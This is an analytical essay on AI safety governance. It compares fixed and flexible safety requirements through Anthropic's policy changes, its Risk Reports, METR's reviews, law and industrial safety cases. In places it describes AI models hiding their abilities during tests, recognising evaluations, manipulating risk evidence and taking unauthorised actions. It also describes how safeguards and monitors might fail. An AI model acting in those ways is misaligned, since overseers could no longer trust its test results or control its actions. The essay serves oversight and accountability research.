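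## Whether outsiders can check a case-by-case judgement

Another advantage of a crude measure is that people outside the company can check it. Suppose a policy requires two people to approve each access to a model's weights. An auditor can draw 60 entries at random from the access records and check each for a second name. If 5% of all entries lack one, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one entry that does. The auditor needs no opinion about AI, and a colleague who checked the same 60 entries would get the same answer.

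If the policy asks for a strong argument that nobody will steal the weights, the auditor has to decide who might try, whether the company's trial attacks resembled what those people would do, and whether the argument leaves out a route they could take. Sampling records won't reveal a route that nobody thought of. Two competent auditors may disagree, and neither can easily prove the other wrong.

The simpler audit also proves less. The second name will be in the records even if that person approves every request without reading it.

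### A test finished three days late

Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under the policy shows that a clear breach can matter little. Anyone who knew the due date and the completion date could work out that a round of tests had finished three days late. But Anthropic says staff used the extra days to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. If so, the company would have learned less about the danger by finishing on time.

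The omission of some test techniques was more serious, because a model that isn't asked to reason step by step may look weaker than it is. An outsider couldn't have discovered this by checking dates. They would have needed to know how to test a language model and to see how the staff had done it.

Anthropic concluded that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. Although it had compared its conduct with a list, it still had to judge for itself how much each departure mattered, and readers could not check that judgement from its short account.

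### Safety cases on oil platforms and aircraft

For decades, other industries have required safety arguments. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Workers had restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve, which they should have learned from the platform's permit system.

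A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the inspections were too superficial to be much use in testing how the platform managed safety. He recommended that each operator write a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to get their cases accepted by the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator. Cullen also wanted offshore safety taken away from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production as well.

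Piper Alpha shows that an inspector can confirm that a permit system exists without learning that the crew doesn't use it properly. No disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since, but this is only weak evidence that safety cases helped, because such disasters are rare and the industry changed in many other ways.

Safety cases can fail too. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the fleet between 2001 and 2005 should have been the best opportunity to find this design weakness.

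In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an investigation for the government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards marked "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the defence company hired as independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading the reports behind it.

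Judging the argument took expertise, but even an auditor who knew nothing about aircraft could have counted the open hazards and seen that it was unfinished. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the equipment. He also wanted a military airworthiness authority independent of the teams managing the aircraft.

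Unlike the Nimrod process, the offshore regime had a separate body that could reject the argument. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to the Nimrod case in this respect, because the company's own leaders decide whether its assessment is good enough.

### How far assessors agree

If qualified people reach different conclusions from the same facts, an outsider who disagrees with a company hasn't necessarily found a mistake. There seem to be no published studies that gave many biosafety assessors the same experiment and measured how often they chose the same controls, though biosafety should be a good field for such a study because WHO asks thousands of laboratories to assess their own risks. WHO and CDC differ over large cultures of SARS-CoV-2, which suggests that even expert bodies don't always agree, but this is only one case.

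Research in other fields is discouraging. David Ball and John Watt, in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), studied how people use risk tables to rate hazards in public leisure activities. Different assessors gave the same hazard very different ratings. Their ratings still differed widely after they had taken time to reflect and learn, partly because they held different beliefs about risk in general.

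In the European project ASSURANCE, which reported in 2002, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. They gave very different estimates of how often particular accidents would happen, but largely agreed on which accidents would be worst.

This suggests that reviewers of an AI safety argument should worry more about a missing danger than about a disputed probability. Competent assessors often disagree about whether something is "unlikely" or "very unlikely". But if a company has left out a danger that most experts would rank near the top, the company is much more likely to be at fault.

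### How Anthropic's own policy provides for review

Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for two outside checks, which roughly match the two kinds of audit. In the first, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared within six months of the last one and reached at least 200 employees, even if the report's conclusion was badly wrong.

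The other check is external review of the reasoning in a Risk Report. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how sound its analysis is, say where they disagree, and suggest how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also comment on what Anthropic has removed from the public version. They must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to criticise. Neither they nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each reviewer.

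A full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the threshold for automated research, and if the redactions are so extensive that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Only the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions are that extensive.

Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not yet done so when the August report appeared.

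Even a highly critical review wouldn't block anything by itself. The chief executive and the responsible officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway. Reviewers may finish after the decision is made, though Anthropic hopes to have full reviews completed before the board and the Trust see the report. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment, since there are no established organisations or procedures for this work.

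### The argument of August 2026

The August 2026 Risk Report makes eight claims in its case about misaligned models, and a reviewer needs a different kind of evidence to check each one. The table simplifies four of the claims.

| Anthropic's claim | What a reviewer would have to judge |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Whether a model could have hidden its abilities during testing |
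| Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without the company knowing is very unlikely | Whether experience with earlier models still applies |
| Catastrophe from known flaws, or from flaws that appear only in some situations, is likely to be mitigated | Whether the safeguards work against a model that tries to avoid them |
| The company has considered the threats sufficiently | What it might have left out |

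The second row has an uncomfortable similarity to the Nimrod, whose long record of safe flying discouraged people from looking for faults.

Listing the claims separately can make the argument look stronger than it is if the claims depend on one another. Suppose a company gives a model a 10% chance of having strong covert abilities, a 2% chance of being severely misaligned without anyone noticing, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a risk of 0.1%.

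But a model with strong covert abilities would also be better at passing alignment tests and avoiding safeguards. If it has those abilities, the other two chances might be 6% and 90%. The risk would then be 0.54%, more than five times the original figure, even though the estimated chance that it has the abilities is unchanged. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer of any such argument should look for this problem. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its case, the possibilities that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that they more often recognise when they are being tested.

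Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, while accepting that the evidence could still support the earlier rating. An outsider can examine the reasons for the change but can't show that either rating is correct.

Claude also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes its review. Claude may well find errors that people miss, but it is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis for risk assessments, and that their developers would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

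A well-constructed argument can also rest on a wrong fact. According to The Next Web, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 133 million conversations went unfiltered, which led Anthropic to view its February verdict less favourably. A routine check that the filters covered every group of users would probably have found the gap much sooner. Someone reviewing only the logic of the February report would have had no reason to suspect it.

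This is the best recent evidence that lists and arguments depend on each other. An argument that classifiers make a model safe holds only if the classifiers are switched on, which a simple audit can confirm.

### What METR found

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's arguments, and they contain more disagreement than a procedural audit could have produced. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to detect misaligned goals if the model had them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the access reviewers had for that earlier work. They saw five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

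In May, METR (2026) criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Some of its objections required expertise. METR thought the argument ignored the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It also doubted that the staff survey revealed much about the risk, because of the small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and METR's own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Another objection was simply about counting, because Anthropic had recorded one missing answer as a negative one.

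METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field, led it to agree that the risk was very low. A reviewer can therefore reject an argument but accept its conclusion, and a pass or fail mark would hide that difference. But METR's agreement depended on the model not being capable enough to be dangerous, which will stop being true if models keep improving.

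The terms of a review affect how much trust it deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says in summary that the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low.

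METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but published less of what it saw. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

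The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but other researchers still can't repeat the analysis.

Such heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies had not removed any information important to METR's conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably a more valuable secret than the behaviour of its agents, so outsiders may find the automated research threshold the hardest to check.

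### What the law and the White House Accord make checkable

California has made some of these documents compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must do the following:

- Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it.
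- Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the part played by outside evaluators.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

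A regulator can easily check most of what SB 53 requires, such as whether a framework exists and whether an incident report arrived on time. But the law does not require an outside audit, and it lets developers choose most of the commitments in their frameworks. This makes it easier to penalise a company for breaking its own rules than for writing weak ones.

Anthropic covers its duties under SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the framework weaker than that policy and said it contained no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable concern for a company facing fines, but if Calvin is right, outsiders can only complain when Anthropic breaks its stronger promises, because only the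 weaker ones are enforceable. When a developer following the EU's Code of Practice replaces a listed security measure, the AI Office at least receives the reasons.

The main federal instrument is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Companies signed it on 29 September 2026 and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

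The auditors will be in place up to a month before they have common standards to audit against. If the standards are specific, for instance about who may approve access to the weights, auditors can compare six companies on the same points. If the standards only require "appropriate" controls, each auditor must decide what that means, and the companies can choose auditors whose interpretation suits them.

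### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture.

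Anthropic argues that evaluators should see its safety evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions, because publishing some of that evidence would help attackers or competitors. This would help because a reviewer who receives only a report depends on what the company chose to include, but someone with access to its systems can look for omissions. For example, embedded evaluators could have checked whether the filters were running on contractors' conversations.

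Outsiders can also assess a whole company instead of a single release. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that doing this periodically was much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model when it goes on sale. Some of those risks come from models that the company uses internally and may never sell.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

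Later, in November, METR made public its disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. This partly addresses the charge about METR's independence, because a reviewer that cared only about pleasing the company would not have done so.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes the findings cannot end the supervision. METR can publish a criticism, but it cannot require Anthropic to add a safeguard or delay a model. A law could narrow this gap by guaranteeing evaluators access and requiring companies to respond publicly to the evaluators' findings. It could also give a regulator the power to reject an inadequate safety argument, as Britain did for oil platforms.

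## Whether flexible requirements hold under commercial pressure

Anthropic decides whether to act on METR's criticisms, and a lenient decision usually earns it more money. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a week, and a six-week delay would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm. The delay would cost the company $600 million, so society as a whole would benefit from it. But if the company would bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay would save it just $100 million.

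Commercial pressure can distort a safety argument even if nobody lies. Staff who want to release a model may accept a weaker test, or call a risk low when they would otherwise have called it moderate. A fixed requirement, set before money is at stake, leaves them fewer such choices.

Defenders of flexible requirements reply that fixed ones face the same pressure. A company that can't meet its own rule can rewrite it, or avoid finding that the rule applies. Anthropic cited the second possibility in arguing for its 2026 policy rewrite. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy required such costly safeguards at its higher thresholds that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached them.

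### The insiders excluded in May 2025

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of its policy removed the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

The exclusion covers, for example, an engineer with authorised access to the servers that run Claude who decides to copy the weights. Anthropic still had to protect the weights against employees without that access.

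There is a reasonable case for the change. The policy already excluded states that targeted Anthropic by compromising its staff, and a company that can't stop an engineer working for a foreign government will struggle to stop the same engineer acting alone. The amendment also settled the staff's disagreement over which insiders ASL-3 had to stop. Companies often discover such ambiguities when they first apply a standard, so late revisions would be common even without commercial pressure.

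Critics objected mainly to the timing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained the day after the activation that Anthropic had quietly lowered the bar at the last minute. Anthropic had the most to gain from a narrower standard in that fortnight, and its own leaders approved the change, though the timing doesn't prove that it changed the standard to avoid failing it.

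Anthropic could have handled this better by keeping the standard and publishing an exception. It would have explained why it did not yet meet the requirement for one group of insiders and given a date for fixing the problem. Readers would have known about the gap on launch day without comparing two versions of the policy.

The case counts against fixed requirements because Anthropic changed the list of attackers, one of the more definite parts of the standard, the first time it was used. But it also counts in their favor, because Anthropic had to change a published sentence, which let Greenblatt object. If the policy had required only a strong argument that theft was unlikely, staff could have judged the risk from insiders acceptable without amending anything.

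### What became conditional in version 3.0

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. It removed Anthropic's description of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and with it the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky calls this the biggest change in the new version.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default also changed. The old policy set demanding safeguards for future models, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with roughly the protections it already has and will add the more demanding ones only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every company waits for the others, security stays where it is under the new policy, whereas the old one would still require stronger security,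 at least until Anthropic justified an exception.

In place of the missing commitments, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it says are not hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on 6 October.

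A nonbinding goal can therefore still lead to completed work. But Anthropic chose this goal because it thought it had a technical way to reach it, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded. The roadmap gives much less assurance about work that would be expensive or might fail, such as security against hostile states.

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at first reacted badly to the rewrite but later defended it with reservations. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which it believed would let less careful companies take the lead. It could keep the promise but use the exception for competitors' behaviour, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option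 because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow.

Although they defend the change, they think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also say that Anthropic let people believe the old promise was more binding than it was, and they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

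They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of ability. These would be a small burden compared with a long pause. The collective action problem explains why Anthropic won't promise to stop alone, but it doesn't explain why the company hasn't made less demanding fixed promises like these.

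A fourth option was to keep the promise and let an outside body decide when the exception applied. The second option creates a temptation because the company that wants the exception also grants it.

The harshest criticism of the rewrite is that AI companies helped create the race they now use as an excuse. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that companies spent years stalling regulation. In remarks to Axios quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he says the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is not entirely fair to Anthropic, since Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. But Williams and Freund make a milder version of the same argument, that if acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage,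 Anthropic should have lobbied harder for rules that bind all of them.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's policy had allowed for competitors' behaviour from the beginning, though at first only in extreme cases. OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
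| Anthropic, October 2024 | A competitor has passed, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while urging the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, if this adds no meaningful risk; say so publicly; stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A competitor has more effective safeguards at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match them |

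OpenAI's clause has two useful limits. The company must publicly acknowledge any adjustment, which gives critics something to respond to, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. But the second limit requires little when the competitor's safeguards are weak. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any filter would be enough. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met.

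The condition about added risk can fail even when everyone applies it honestly. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help terrorists. If only one releases its model with weak safeguards, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and if both do, it is 1.1%. Once the first releases its model, the second can truthfully say that its release adds only 0.1 percentage points. The first can then say that withdrawing its model would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points. Neither has a reason to change course, although together they could remove the whole 1.1%.

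A clause that lets a company relax safeguards because of its competitors can weaken a fixed level as easily as it can weaken a case-by-case assessment. Anthropic's 2024 clause applied to safeguards that the policy otherwise required, so whether they stayed mandatory depended on the company's own judgment of its competitors.

The most recent clause in the table does the opposite, because it commits Anthropic to copying better safeguards. Amodei believes that market forces already encourage this. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants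 to hear it. Competition for staff probably spreads some safeguards, but it is less likely to spread one that would make a company lose its lead.

### Meeting a threshold on the eve of a share offering

Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research while it was going public. The company first filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In an amendment on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic said in the same amendment that it was considering revising its policy to keep humans in control of frontier development.

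In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. The company began presenting the offering to investors the same day, according to its *Announcements* page.

According to Techkoll's Swedish digest *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's IPO that the company had activated part of its policy. That report was probably based on the amendment of 10 November. Two days after the amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

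Activation in this case means carrying out plans, whereas in May 2025 Anthropic switched on a defined package of safeguards, ASL-3. One plan is to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Anthropic had partly excluded insider threats from ASL-3.

When a company declares a safety threshold met just before selling shares, it is hard to tell whether it is resisting commercial pressure or responding to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its competitors if it failed. An investor who believes this may see news that AI is about to double the pace of progress as a reason to buy. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 18 November,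 Tegmark similarly accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage.

Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. It may have disclosed the threshold there first because an omission could cost it more in a prospectus than in any other document.

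The announcement fits Anthropic's claim that lighter consequences make a company more willing to admit that it has reached a threshold. Reaching this one under version 3.4 required much less of Anthropic than a similar finding would have under version 2.1. But Anthropic made the consequences lighter by removing most of the protection that the threshold used to trigger.

### Pauses that no rule required

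Some of Anthropic's other decisions in 2026 were expensive. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. These criteria were a fixed condition for ending the work, although Anthropic apparently wrote them only after the incidents.

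On 30 November, Amodei described three further delays, which some news reports ran together:

- **General release.** Anthropic had paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers against misuse, which it had found were below the standard that more capable models require.
- **Use inside the company.** It had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
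- **Training.** It had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the six-week delay applied to the model's release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and other accounts of the essay say it applies to pretraining. Lotz reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the delay. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

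Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would pause even when its policy implied that it would. But Anthropic delayed training at least twice within a year of dropping its promise to pause, so a company with a flexible policy can still make costly decisions in favour of safety.

The commercial harm from the delays is difficult to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to do the company much harm.

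In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. The delay may therefore do very little to slow AI progress overall, though it may matter a good deal to Anthropic's position among its rivals.

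### The waiting period as a fixed rule

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a different kind of restraint, a waiting period required by law. After training a frontier model with significantly greater abilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the abilities of future ones. A qualified agency could then extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

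Anthropic has adopted a shorter version "as an experiment". The commitment, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers the first 14 days after the company trains each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities".

The 14-day wait is a fixed rule because nobody has to estimate how dangerous the model is. If Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March, its researchers may start using it to improve the next one on 15 March, whether the safety tests go well or badly. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could search the usage records from those 14 days.

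Parts of the rule still need judgement. A company that improves a model in many small steps might say that no single step advances the frontier. It might also describe a project as safety research even though it would also make future models more capable. A regulator could reduce the first problem by starting the rule's time period after any training run above a certain size.

The 14-day waiting rule is also crude, because it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and a company could let that time pass without running any tests. Its main advantage is that a company can't shorten the wait by writing a more optimistic risk assessment.

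Critics mostly complain that the wait is too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

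A company can easily keep a promise that delays it by two weeks. If Anthropic keeps this one, that will be only weak evidence that it would keep a fixed rule as demanding as the old ASL-4 was supposed to be.

Under the legal version, by contrast, the company would face a fixed minimum period that only the agency could change, and only by lengthening it. The EU's containment levels for laboratories have a similar structure.

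Amodei also discusses two broader ways the government could slow AI down. It could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The cap is a fixed rule that a regulator could enforce by measuring computing power, while blocking requires a judgement about each model. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking, because it gives companies a reason to make their technology safer.

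Lifland prefers the cap. He thinks nobody can yet assess risk well enough to avoid disputed decisions about individual models. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

### Separating flexibility from enforcement

The table uses examples from AI and other fields to separate flexible requirements from an organization's freedom to judge itself. Anthropic's critics often treat the two as a single fault.

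| | The company enforces the requirement | An outside body enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | ASL-3's list of attackers; the 14-day wait | EU containment levels for laboratories; the proposed 60-to-90-day wait |
| **Flexible** | Anthropic's arguments in its Risk Reports | Safety cases for British oil platforms |

Nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions so far belong in the first column. Anthropic narrowed a fixed requirement days before having to meet it, and later turned a required argument about AI research into a recommendation. Pressure may have influenced both decisions, so they give little reason to blame flexible wording in particular. In version 3.0, Anthropic loosened its requirements and weakened its promises at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how the looser requirements would have fared if they had still been binding.

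The lack of an enforcer seems to be the larger problem. Within Anthropic, the closest thing to one is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. British regulators, by contrast, can reject an oil company's safety case, and the company can't then rewrite the regulations.

The wording would still matter if there were an enforcer. A regulator has much less to prove when researchers use a new model on day nine of a 60-day wait than when a safety argument seems weak. Challenging the argument means winning a technical dispute with a company that has more staff and better information, and that may lose money every week the dispute lasts. Fixed wording also has some value without an enforcer, as the amendment of May 2025 showed.

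Anthropic's 14-day wait may be the best test so far of whether flexible requirements hold under commercial pressure. The wait is specific enough that evaluators inside the company can report a breach, but they can't prevent one. The pressure to cut it short will be greatest when Anthropic finishes training a model just after a competitor has taken the lead.
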